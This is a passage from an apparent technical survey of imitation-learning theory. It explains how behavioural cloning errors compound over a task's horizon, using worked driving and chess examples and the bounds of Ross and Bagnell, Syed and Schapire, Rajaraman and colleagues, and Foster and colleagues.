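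With the log loss, the best policy reproduces the expert's mixture of actions. If the policy goes straight with probability p, its average loss on this image is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). The minimum is 0.67, at p = 0.6, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.85 at p = 0.99. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a policy with separate probabilities for each state minimises the log loss by taking each action as often as the expert did in the recordings.

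If the computer takes the most probable action from such a policy, it will always go straight for the image above, whereas drawing actions according to their probabilities preserves the mixture. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess program that users steer with text, defines a measure of accuracy for each method. Top-move accuracy is how often the most probable action matches the human's. Expected accuracy is the average probability the policy gave to the human's action. For that image, a perfect model of the driver would score 60 per cent on the first and 52 per cent on the second.

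Dividing all the scores by a *temperature* τ before applying the softmax makes the probabilities more even if τ is above 1 and more extreme if it is below 1. The 60/40 mixture becomes 69/31 at τ = 0.5 and 98/2 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches always taking the most probable action.

The right choice depends on why the expert varies. If the 40 per cent are mistakes, taking the most probable action removes them. But a poker player who occasionally bluffs does so on purpose, and a clone that never bluffed would be easy to beat.

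Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed how much removing slips can improve performance. They trained a network to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players rated up to 1,000. With a temperature close to zero, the network played at a rating of roughly 1,450 to 1,500. It surpassed the players it had learned from only at low temperatures. Their explanation is that choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes. They also prove that, for a single decision, sampling from the average of several experts can't do better than the best of them.

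Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. But the vote can't correct mistakes that most players share. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because those players' moves were less varied.

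An inconsistent expert is also harder to measure. If the driver goes straight half the time in some state and the recordings contain that state 100 times, the recorded share will typically be off by about five percentage points. This error shrinks as 1/√n, much more slowly than the 1/n of the realisable bound. But Rajaraman and colleagues found that when every state and step has its own probabilities, the average performance gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. The recorded shares are as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors cancel on average over many possible sets of recordings. Engineers have only one set, though, and Foster and colleagues prove that the gap for a single set can still be of order 1/√n.

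### From disagreement to lost reward

The bounds so far concern only how often the clone disagrees with the expert. Syed and Schapire asked what a given rate of disagreement can cost in reward. They assume that each of their H classifiers, one per step, has an error of at most ε on the states the expert visits at that step. The clone always picks a single action in a given state, but the expert may choose at random. The reward for any state lies between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. Their first theorem then holds for every expert, good or bad:

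J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2√ε · H² · Rmax

The factor H² accounts for an early departure from the expert's behaviour that ruins the rest of the run. The square root comes from the expert's randomness. An expert can disagree with the clone at a rate of ε either by usually taking the clone's action but occasionally doing something else, or by disagreeing often in a few states.

To handle both, the proof picks a threshold ε₁ and calls a state good if the expert takes the clone's action there with probability at least 1 − ε₁. In the remaining states, the expert disagrees with the clone more than ε₁ of the time, so these states can make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the expert's states, or the total disagreement would exceed ε. The good states contribute a loss of at most ε₁H²Rmax, and the others at most (ε/ε₁)H²Rmax. The sum is smallest when ε₁ = √ε, which gives the theorem. If the expert is deterministic,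 the clone's action in any state is either always right or always wrong, so the first kind of disagreement disappears and ε replaces 2√ε.

The second theorem is for experts who are close to the best possible policy. Let Δ be the expert's own shortfall, meaning the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the expert. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4ε · H³ · Rmax + Δ.

The clone drops the expert's occasional alternative actions. This can reduce performance only by as much as those alternatives were adding, which is little if the expert is already near the optimum, because there is little room for improvement.

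For a task with 10 steps and Rmax = 1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Error ε | Any expert | Optimal expert (Δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.0025 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.000025 | 1 | 0.1 |

The total reward is at most 10, so the first two rows are uninformative. Both bounds become informative when ε falls below 1/(4H²). For the car, with H = 600, that means fewer than one error in 1.4 million steps, which no realistic set of recordings could establish.

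The theorems are more useful for comparing experts. Halving the first bound requires dividing ε by four, while halving the second bound, for an optimal expert, requires only halving ε. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations from an arbitrary expert but only twice as many from an optimal one. Syed and Schapire conclude that good experts are easier to imitate as well as more worth imitating. The advantage fades for an expert with a sizeable Δ, because more data doesn't reduce that term.

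They illustrate the idea with an optimal expert who has two equally good actions in every state and picks between them at random. A clone that always takes the same one will disagree with the expert at least half the time, however many demonstrations it has, but it will lose no reward. The driver who passes a box on the left or the right with equal probability is an example, provided both sides are equally safe. Neither theorem shows that such a clone is harmless, since with ε = 0.5 both bounds are larger than the total reward.

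A high error rate can therefore be harmless, but without seeing rewards the learner cannot tell a harmless disagreement from a harmful one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this problem for single-step tasks, such as answering a question with several correct answers. An expert might choose among the correct answers in a very complicated way. A realisable policy class would have to capture that choice, even though it does not affect whether the answer is correct.

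The paper instead assumes that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a limited set of candidates. It shows that maximising likelihood (equivalently, minimising log loss) can fail under this weaker assumption. It also gives another method that does almost as well as the expert, using a number of demonstrations that grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rules. If the expert's answers are always correct, that number also grows in proportion to 1/ε rather than 1/ε², where ε is now the tolerated shortfall in reward. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, 1/ε is 100 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

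### Predicting moves and winning games

Board games let researchers measure agreement with human moves separately from playing strength. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict human moves from a collection of amateur games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. On a separate set of professional games, the first network's top choice matched the human move 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero's. But when each network guided a program that searched ahead before moving, AlphaGo Zero played better, and it was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting its training.

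A move that differs from the professional's counts as an error even if it is better. The original AlphaGo addressed this with a second stage of training after cloning, which adjusted its network towards winning games. Silver (2016) calls this the correct goal, as opposed to predictive accuracy.

Sometimes the goal is to predict what a human would do. A practice opponent for a beginner, for example, should make a beginner's mistakes. The Maia chess networks are designed for this, and the first version, from 2020, matches the human move about 52 per cent of the time. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) reached 57.1 per cent with Maia-3, which also receives the players' ratings and the previous seven positions. They also trained a network with the same basic design on games the chess engine Leela had played against itself. That network made Leela more than 100 rating points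 stronger, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish, usually considered the strongest engine, in several tournaments. Whether a network learns to predict human moves or to play well depends largely on whose moves serve as labels.

Maia-3's input does not include the clock. A player with ten minutes left may respond very differently to a position than one with five seconds left. From the board alone, their choices look inconsistent, and training with the log loss produces a mixture of relaxed and hurried play. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added the remaining time and the pace of recent moves to the input. On 1.49 million positions from May 2026, their network matched 56.79 per cent of human moves and Maia-3 matched 55.45 per cent. Part of that difference could have other causes, since Maia-3 was trained on a different selection of games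 and on no moves played in severe time trouble.

Dziwniel and Lu therefore also trained two smaller networks on the same data, one with the clock and one without. The networks' accuracy differed most when players had less than 5 per cent of their time left. In those positions, the network with the clock matched 59.05 per cent of human moves and the one without it matched 56.61 per cent. They also sampled moves from both networks and used Stockfish to evaluate them. The network without the clock predicted human moves less accurately but played better, with moves that were better than the humans' by an average of 0.15 pawns. The moves of the network with the clock were about as good as the humans'. Humans blundered in 11.6 per cent of these positions, the network with the clock in 11.4 per cent and the one without it in 9.5 per cent.

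The quality figures come from a single training run of each network, but a further test supports the explanation. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock the same positions again and set its clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell from 11.4 to 9.0 per cent.

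## How one mistake leads to others: the quadratic bound

ε measures error only on the states the expert visits, so two policies with the same ε can behave very differently elsewhere, and the recordings do not show which is better.

### States without examples

Suppose the lane-keeping car receives only its distance from the centre of the lane instead of an image. The driver goes straight within 0.2 metres of the centre, steers back when the car is further out, and never lets it get more than 0.4 metres out. One policy that fits the recordings is to steer back at any distance above 0.2 metres. Another is to steer back between 0.2 and 0.4 metres and go straight everywhere else. Both match the driver on all 60,000 rows and would match on another 60 million. But if the car ends up 0.9 metres off centre, only the first policy will return it to the lane.

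There are usually many such policies. With three actions and ten unvisited states, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to choose the missing actions, and all of them give the same ε.

A neural network still produces an output in these states, because its learned weights can be applied to any image. The output may well be sensible, since steering back at any distance is the simpler of the two rules above and a network might easily learn it. But the output also depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and whichever features happened to predict the driver's commands, such as the ditch that ALVINN relied on. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the learner also has no information about where its actions would lead in an unvisited state, so it cannot plan a good action. Without further assumptions, its choice there is essentially arbitrary.

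A very small error can put the car in such a state. Say that at step 212 the car is slightly left of centre, and the learned policy steers left where the driver would have gone straight. This does no harm at first, since the car is still well inside its lane. But the car now points a little to the left, and unless the next few commands correct this, it will be close to the left marking after about a second. The recordings contain few images from there, and in many of them the driver is already turning back, so examples of a car still heading outwards are even rarer. After another second the car crosses the marking, and the recordings contain no examples from beyond it.

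Suppose the car needs five correct commands in a row to get back on course, and that errors are independent. With the earlier invented error rates of 1, 10 and 60 per cent, the chance of this is 95 per cent near the centre, 59 per cent close to a marking and 1 per cent beyond it. If the car crosses the marking at step 232 and never returns, it loses the reward for all 369 remaining steps, even though the command that first sent it off course lost no reward when the computer issued it.

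*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the same failure in a racing video game. A linear predictor learned to map screenshots to steering angles from a person's driving, but the resulting policy soon drove off the road. Bagnell rules out both an overly simple predictor and a shortage of examples as the cause. A linear predictor is adequate for this game, and its errors on held-out data were close to its training errors. Even with very large training sets, the policy still left the track several times per lap.

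### Deriving the bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much reward a policy can lose this way. Their bound assumes a deterministic expert and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and it depends only on ε and the horizon H.

The proof is easiest to follow if we imagine the driver and the learned policy each making the same drive, with the same traffic and gusts of wind. Both start from the same image, and as long as they choose the same commands, the images stay the same for both. Their first disagreement therefore always happens in a state that the driver also reaches, where ε measures the policy's errors.

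Let ε₁ be the probability of a disagreement at step 1 of the driver's run, ε₂ the probability at step 2, and so on. The per-step error ε is the average of these H numbers, so their sum is Hε. The probability of at least one disagreement during the drive can't be more than this sum:

P(at least one disagreement) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H = Hε

The sum can be too high, because it counts a drive with three disagreements three times, but it cannot be too low. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, the exact probability of at least one disagreement is 1 − (1 − ε)^H. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 63 per cent, while the sum is 100 per cent.

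On a drive without any disagreement, the policy earns exactly what the driver earns. On any other drive, the driver earns at most H and the policy at least 0, so the policy loses at most H. Multiplying the largest possible loss by the largest possible probability gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H × Hε = H²ε.

The proof needs no assumption about what the policy does after its first mistake, because it already allows for the loss of everything.

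Syed and Schapire use the same argument as one step in proving their bound for experts who may choose at random. Their general bound is informative about the car only if it makes fewer than one error in 1.4 million steps. For a deterministic expert, the bound H²ε is much more useful, because it falls below H, the largest possible loss, when ε is below 1/H, or one error in 600 steps. If ε is 0.0001, at most 6 per cent of drives contain a disagreement, and the average loss is at most 36 points out of 600. If ε is 0.01, H²ε is 3,600 points, which is more than the policy could lose, so the bound doesn't help.

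The argument also extends to experts who act at random, provided we measure disagreement differently. Suppose the driver goes straight 60 per cent of the time in some state and the policy does so 55 per cent of the time, and both otherwise steer right. If both base their choice on the same random number, they disagree only 5 per cent of the time. This is the smallest possible rate of disagreement, and it is called the *total variation distance* between the two sets of probabilities. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a bound of order H²ε still holds if ε is the average of this distance over the expert's states. However, the distance shrinks only slowly with more recordings.

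### When a mistake happens

The bound can be made sharper by taking account of when the first disagreement happens. At step t, only H − t + 1 steps remain, including the current one, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + 1 × ε_H.

Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, reaches the same sum by analyzing the drive one step at a time. At each step, the policy has either followed the expert so far or already made a mistake. If it has made a mistake, the proof counts the step as completely lost. The chance of an earlier mistake grows by at most ε_t with each step, so the sum includes each ε_t again at every later step.

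If the errors are equally likely at every step, the sum is H(H + 1)ε/2, or about half of H²ε. If they all fall in the last step, it is only Hε. It reaches H²ε only if they all fall in the first step. For H = 600 and ε = 0.0001, these cases give 18, 0.06 and 36 points. A test that measures only the average error cannot distinguish between the three cases.

### If the task has a single reward of 1

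Many tasks have one outcome, success or failure, instead of a reward at every step. A robot that has to pick up an object might earn 1 if it is holding the object at the end and 0 if it is not. A disagreement can then cost at most 1 instead of H, and the same argument gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Hε.

A robot that needs 20 steps and has a per-step error of 0.5 per cent will therefore fail at most 10 percentage points more often than its expert. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) obtains this bound by adapting Ross and Bagnell's proof. All terms except the one for the last step disappear, because a failure counts only once. When the robot fails no longer matters either, since dropping the object at the last step counts as much as knocking it off the table at the first.

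The same paper also gives a bound that ignores harmless disagreements. A robot that approaches a cup from the left when its expert would have come from the right may disagree with the expert at every step and still succeed. The paper calls an action catastrophic if success is impossible after it. If ε now stands for the probability of a catastrophic action at a step, given that the robot has not already taken one, the failure rate is at most H(ε + c). Here c is an upper bound on the probability that the environment makes success impossible at any one step, for example because the cup slips.

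Mistakes can still compound in these tasks. The bound is smaller because the total reward is now 1 instead of up to H. As a fraction of the total reward, the largest possible loss is Hε in both cases. If each mistake reduced the reward only at its own step, that fraction would be ε. Compounding can therefore multiply the fraction lost by as much as H, however we scale the reward.

### A three-state example that reaches the bound

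Ross and Bagnell showed that the actual cost can come close to their upper bound, using a three-state example that Sokolov describes in detail. Every run starts in s₀. The expert takes action a₁ there, moves to s₁, and then stays in s₁ by taking a₂ at every remaining step. The expert would take a₁ in s₂ but never goes there. Over H steps, it therefore spends 1/H of its time in s₀, (H − 1)/H in s₁ and none in s₂. Each step costs 1 if the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise.

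Now consider a learned policy that takes the wrong action in s₀ with probability Hε, and always takes a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. (This requires ε to be at most 1/H, since a probability cannot be more than 1.) Its errors on the expert's states are:

| State | Expert's share of steps | Learned policy's error rate | Contribution to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1/H | Hε | ε |
| s₁ | (H − 1)/H | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

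The per-step error is ε, as required. On a fraction 1 − Hε of runs, the policy makes no mistakes and loses nothing. On the rest, it takes the wrong action in s₀, moves to s₂, and takes the wrong action at every remaining step, so it loses all H points. The average loss is Hε × H = H²ε, which equals the bound.

Suppose s₀ is a motorway slip road, s₁ the correct lane and s₂ the hard shoulder. With H = 600 and ε = 0.0001, the car takes the wrong turn on 6 per cent of its drives and then spends the rest of the minute on the hard shoulder, for an average loss of 36 points per drive. If the expert took over right after the wrong turn, the car would lose only one point on that drive, because every later action would match the expert's. The other 599 points lost on a drive with a wrong turn come from the policy's behaviour in s₂, which does not affect ε.

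This example rules out a smaller general bound in terms of H and ε alone. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) discusses this as a limit on the worst-case ratio between the performance gap and the error rate. Improving on H² requires knowing more about the task, the policy or how the policy was trained.

### Errors that feed the next prediction

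Alongside the three-state example, Ross and colleagues cite one that Kääriäinen gave in 2006. The task is to assign one of two labels to each item in a sequence, and the learned policy makes errors throughout the run rather than only at the start.

A program might label each word of a text as English or French, using the word itself and the label of the previous word. In training, the previous label is always correct, but in use it is whatever the program has just chosen.

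Suppose that the whole text is in English and that the program has learned to rely on the previous label, repeating it with probability 1 − ε and switching with probability ε. Its error rate on the training inputs is ε, because the previous label there is always "English" and the program is wrong only when it switches. But in use, once it switches to "French", it keeps repeating "French" until it happens to switch again. A driving policy that receives its own last command can get stuck in the same way.

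Let w_t be the probability that the label is wrong after t steps, starting from a correct one. A label is wrong if the previous one was wrong and the program repeated it, or if the previous one was right and the program switched:

w_{t+1} = (1 − ε)w_t + ε(1 − w_t)

Starting from w₀ = 0, this gives

w_t = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2.

With ε = 0.01, the label is wrong 1 per cent of the time after one step, 9 per cent after ten and 43 per cent after a hundred. Adding up these probabilities over H steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

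H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 28.7. If each label were wrong with probability ε regardless of the previous one, the expected number of wrong labels would be 1.

While Hε is small, the formula is close to H(H + 1)ε/2, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of mistakes. But in a very long text, the program eventually has switched so many times that its label is right about half the time, and from then on mistakes accumulate at a steady rate of one for every two words.

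### If the first mistake is permanent

In Kääriäinen's example, a second switch repairs the damage done by the first. The loss is greater if nothing repairs it. Suppose the car departs from the driver's commands with probability ε at each step, as long as it has not done so before, and after its first departure earns nothing for the rest of the drive. Rajaraman and colleagues use this case to explain where the H² comes from. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1 points. Adding up over all steps gives an expected loss of

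H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^H) / ε.

For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the car loses about 37.2 steps per drive on average. It completes 37 per cent of its drives without a mistake and loses an average of 59 steps on the others.

The table below compares the two examples with the case of independent mistakes and with the bound. The last column shows the smaller of H²ε and H, because a policy cannot lose more than the total reward.

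| H | ε | Independent mistakes | Kääriäinen's example | First mistake permanent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 600 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 125.6 | 149.1 | 360 |

With ε at 0.1 per cent, going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the loss by 3.7 in Kääriäinen's example and by 3.9 when the first mistake is permanent, close to the factor of four expected from quadratic growth. Going from 200 to 600 steps multiplies it by 7.1 and 7.9 respectively, less than the factor of nine that quadratic growth would give. At 600 steps, Hε is 0.6 and many runs already contain a mistake, so the loss per step has less room to grow.

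The two examples also differ little when ε is small and the run is short, because a second switch is unlikely to come in time to help. At 600 steps the difference is larger, but both losses are still more than 200 times the loss from independent mistakes.

### Why cloned policies need not fail quadratically

Bagnell's summary, that order H²ε mistakes is "the best we can hope for", is correct about what one can guarantee from H and ε alone. A particular policy may make fewer mistakes, because the proof assumes the worst at every point after the first disagreement. People often take the bound to mean that behavioural cloning fails quadratically, and Bagnell's wording is easy to read that way.

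In practice, the effects of a mistake are often temporary. If the car usually gets back on course within k steps of a mistake, each mistake adds at most about k points to the loss, and the total is roughly Hεk. With H = 600, ε = 0.001 and k = 20 (two seconds), that comes to 12 points, compared with 149 in the table for a mistake that is never repaired. Bagnell therefore suggests thinking of H in the bound as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can still do harm, which may be much shorter than the task.

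In the racing game, for example, the cloned policy left the track three or four times per lap on average. It could continue after each failure, so no single failure ruined the rest of the race. If the rate stays the same, failures grow linearly with the number of laps, even though errors compound in the moments before each failure. Ten laps will have 30 or 40 failures, which is ten times as many as one lap, whereas quadratic growth would give a hundred times as many.

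Another difficulty is that the bound treats ε as given, when it may depend on H. In the three-state example, suppose the policy takes the wrong turn on 6 per cent of its drives, whatever their length. The slip road is one step out of H, so ε is 0.06/H. For H = 600, ε is 0.0001 and the loss is 36 points. For H = 1,200, ε is 0.00005 and the loss is 72 points, so doubling the length of the drive doubles the loss rather than quadrupling it. The loss in this example grows quadratically only if ε stays fixed, which means the policy takes the wrong turn on a larger share of drives as they get longer. There is no obvious reason why a real policy would do that.

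The bound also doesn't specify how quickly ε falls as the number of demonstrations grows. Sokolov remarks that cloning could have produced the bad policy in the three-state example, since that policy's error on the expert's states is only ε. Rajaraman and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that cloning does as well as the expert in that example after a single demonstration. Every demonstration contains both s₀ and s₁, and the expert's action in each state never varies, so a learner that copies the recorded actions makes no mistakes there. It has no recorded action for s₂, but it never reaches that state.

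The two views are compatible. A learner that can fit the recordings exactly will avoid the wrong turn, but one that can't may still take it. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot match the expert everywhere. For example, a network may be too small to tell the slip road from a similar-looking exit. More demonstrations will then not reduce ε to zero, and the bound is a reasonable warning of how much the remaining error could compound.

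Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that in some tasks the loss grows quadratically in H for a fixed number of demonstrations. For any learning method, there is a task with |S| states in which the average gap after n demonstrations is at least of order |S|H²/n. Cloning matches this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor across all tasks of this kind.

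The construction depends on states too rare for the demonstrations to cover. At each step, the policy has a chance of up to about |S|/n of entering a state that no demonstration contains. It has to guess there, and a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the run. This can happen at any of the H steps and lose up to H points each time, so the loss is of order |S|H²/n. If the task becomes twice as long, keeping the loss constant therefore takes four times as many demonstrations.

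This is also a worst case, but over tasks rather than over policies with a given ε. It allows the expert to act differently in the same state at different steps, so what the learner learns at one step may be useless at the next. In driving, by contrast, the expert's response to a car drifting left is much the same at step 50 as at step 500. Under suitable conditions on the policy class and the reward, the gap need not grow with the horizon. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss of reward, training on states the learner reaches can reduce the growth to linear. With continuous actions, the gap can grow faster than quadratically because small deviations may grow exponentially.

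Knowing how the environment responds to actions also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues assume the learner has an exact model of these responses, and describe a method whose average gap is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/n for a deterministic expert. The method copies the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations, and elsewhere uses the model to choose actions that keep its state distribution close to the expert's. To guarantee the same gap on a task four times as long, it needs eight times as many demonstrations, compared with sixteen times as many for plain cloning.

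## When a longer task does not make errors compound

The per-step error ε counts every wrong step, but the proof of the quadratic bound already treats the rest of a drive as lost after the first disagreement, so later disagreements cannot add to the loss. The share of drives with at least one disagreement therefore limits the loss. For this reason, Foster and colleagues analysed whole trajectories instead of single steps, and found conditions under which a longer task does not make cloning harder.

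### Counting drives instead of steps

Let η be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the driver at least once during a drive. Suppose the driver is deterministic, and Π is a finite class of deterministic policies that includes the driver's. Training can then find a policy that matches the driver on every row of the n recorded drives.

A policy with a given η matches n independent drives with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. The calculation that produced the earlier bound on ε therefore gives

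η ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound on η has the same right-hand side as the bound on ε. Since η can be up to H times as large as ε, the bound on η is a much stronger result, and it needs no extra data.

To convert η into lost reward, let R be the most that a run can earn in total, with zero as the least. For the car, R is 600. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the policy loses nothing on a drive without a disagreement and at most R on any other. Therefore

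J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ R × η ≤ R × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 drives, η is at most 1.7 per cent, and the car loses at most about 10 of its 600 points on average. If we instead bound ε by 1.7 per cent and apply H²ε, the bound on the loss is about 6,000 points, ten times the most the car could lose.

Doubling the length of the drive doubles R, so the bound rises to about 20 points out of 1,200, which is still 1.7 per cent. If the task instead gives a single reward of 1 for success, R stays at 1 and the bound does not change.

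The proof works because η is the same whether the driver or the policy is steering. Their drives are identical until the first disagreement, so a disagreement is equally likely on the driver's drives and the policy's. Foster and colleagues call this symmetry perhaps the most critical step in their proof. Per-step error does not have this symmetry. In the invented lane example, it was 1.3 per cent on the driver's states and 5.3 per cent on the policy's.

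### Why the quadratic bound is still correct

The older argument first bounds ε by log(|Π|/δ)/n and then bounds the gap by H²ε. Each bound is tight for some policies, but both are never tight for the same policy. The table compares three policies with the same per-step error of 0.01 per cent on 600-step drives. They differ only in how their errors are spread over the drives.

| Errors on each affected drive | Share of drives affected (η) | Largest average loss | Chance of matching 100 recorded drives |
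|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.01% | 0.06 points | 99% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 0.6 points | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 36 points | 0.2% |

The policy with 600 errors on each affected drive resembles the one that is always wrong in fog. Recordings will probably miss its errors, but its average loss is small because fog is rare. The policy with one error per affected drive resembles the car that takes the wrong slip road. It loses the full H²ε, but a hundred recordings will almost always reveal its error. Bounding the loss through ε combines the difficulty of detecting the fog policy's errors with the loss of the slip-road policy.

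This explanation depends on the trained policy matching every recorded row. Suppose training stops with six errors left among the 60,000 rows, each on a different drive. The per-step error on the recordings is 0.01 per cent, but the policy may take the wrong slip road on 6 per cent of drives. Foster and colleagues confirm that the loss can again be as large as RH times the remaining per-step error, which is 36 points here.

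### What the log loss adds

Most networks output probabilities, and a policy that samples its actions will rarely match a long drive exactly. Even if it gives the driver's command a probability of 0.999 at every step, it has only a 55 per cent chance of choosing all 600 commands correctly. Foster and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities that the two policies give to whole trajectories. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

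D² = Σ (√P̂(o) − √P*(o))²,

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories o, and P̂(o) and P*(o) are their probabilities under the learned policy and the driver. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if the two policies have no trajectory in common.

Minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded drives most probable, so it selects a bad policy only if that policy makes them at least as probable as the driver's own policy does. Let r be the probability of one recorded drive under the bad policy divided by its probability under the driver's policy. Averaged over the driver's drives, √r equals 1 − D²/2. For n independent drives, the product of the n square roots averages (1 − D²/2)ⁿ.

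The bad policy wins only if this product is at least 1. The chance that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is never more than its average, so the bad policy wins with probability at most (1 − D²/2)ⁿ. This is the earlier argument with D²/2 in place of η, and it gives

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This holds whether or not the driver is consistent. If the driver is deterministic, D² also limits η. Let q be the probability that the policy chooses all of the driver's commands on a particular drive. Then η is the average of 1 − q, and D² is the average of 2(1 − √q), which is never smaller. Foster and colleagues use a looser version of this inequality, with an extra factor of 4, and arrive at

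J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

For the car with a million policies and δ = 0.05, this bound is 84 points with 1,000 drives and 8.4 points with 10,000. It is looser than the bound for deterministic policies, but it shrinks just as fast and has no separate factor of H. Similar results hold for some infinite policy classes. For softmax policies whose scores are weighted sums of d fixed features, the gap is of order Rd/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

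Foster and colleagues also show that the guarantee still holds when training is imperfect. If the total log loss per drive is above its minimum by some amount, the loss in reward increases by at most the order of R times that amount. This factor can't be compared directly with the factor RH for the 0-1 loss, because the 0-1 error is an average over steps, while the excess log loss is a sum over the drive. An excess of 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.06 per drive, and 0.06 × 600 is again 36 points.

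### One policy for every step

The bounds depend on H indirectly if a longer task needs a larger policy class. Suppose the car's input is one of 20 positions in the lane. A single policy for the whole drive assigns one of three commands to each position, so there are 3²⁰ possible policies, and the logarithm of this number is 22. With a separate policy for each of the 600 steps, the logarithm is 600 times as large, about 13,200. For δ = 0.05, bringing the bound on η down to 2.5 per cent takes 1,000 drives with the shared policy and about 528,000 with separate policies.

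Foster and colleagues summarise the consequences for a deterministic expert as follows, where Π₁ is the set of policies available for a single step:

| Total reward | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per run | log\|Π\| / n | H log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Up to 1 per step | H log\|Π\| / n | H² log\|Π₁\| / n |

The growth in the bottom right corner is quadratic because one factor of H comes from the amount of reward at stake and the other from the number of separate policies to learn.

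With separate policies, no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. The lower bound of order |S|H²/n from Rajaraman and colleagues applies here. It holds even if the learner drives n times itself and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches, because many states can remain unvisited after those n runs. On some of these tasks, interactive methods such as DAgger therefore cannot beat cloning, although they can help when the expert recovers easily from mistakes.

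Engineers nearly always use one network for all steps, though it may still act differently at different times. For example, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can take account of its position in a sequence while using the same weights throughout. The bound depends on how much there is to learn in total.

Linear growth is the best possible guarantee for shared policies when every step has a reward. To see why, suppose fog occurs on one drive in n, and the driver follows one of two opposite rules in fog. As in the earlier example, the n recordings have about a 37 per cent chance of containing no fog. The learner must then guess the rule, and if it guesses wrong, it may lose all H points on every foggy drive, so the average loss is about 0.18H/n. Access to the driver does not help much, because fog is just as rare when the learner is driving. Foster and colleagues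 prove a lower bound of order H/n for a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, even when a single wrong action costs only one point.

These comparisons count drives, however long the expert takes to label each one. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. They describe an interactive method that asks for one label per run. For a deterministic expert in the policy class, its gap after N labels is at most of order μH log|Π|/N, where μ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Cloning with the same number of labelled states has a bound of order RH log|Π|/N. If R is 600 and μ is 6, the interactive bound is a hundred times smaller. An expert on call can therefore be worth paying for if each interactive label costs well under a hundred times as much as a recorded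 one.

### Experts who vary

Counting drives with a disagreement is useless when the driver is inconsistent, because even an exact copy of the driver would disagree with the original somewhere on almost every drive. If a drive has ten points where the driver goes straight 60 per cent of the time and steers right otherwise, two independent sets of choices agree at all ten only 0.14 per cent of the time.

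The bound on D² still holds, but it says less about reward. In general, the gap is at most R × D, and D shrinks only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues improve on this by measuring how much the expert's random choices matter. At each step, they compare the expected total reward before the choice with the expected total after it. The sum of the average squared differences over all steps is σ², and the gap is at most of order

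√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(n) × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

σ is zero for a deterministic expert, and also for a driver who chooses at random between two equally good ways around a box, so only the faster term remains. But σ can be as large as R. If we ignore the constants and the faster term, the bound for the car after 1,000 drives is then about 78 points. If each choice changes the expected total by at most two points, σ² is at most 2,400 and the bound drops to about 6 points.

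If σ grows in proportion to H, the number of drives needed to keep the slower term at a fixed number of points grows in proportion to H². This growth comes from the difficulty of estimating probabilities, rather than from mistakes that lead to other mistakes. As a fraction of the total reward, the slower term doesn't grow with H. Foster and colleagues also construct tasks with only three states in which any learner, even one that can query the expert, has at least a one in eight chance of losing an amount of order σ/√n.

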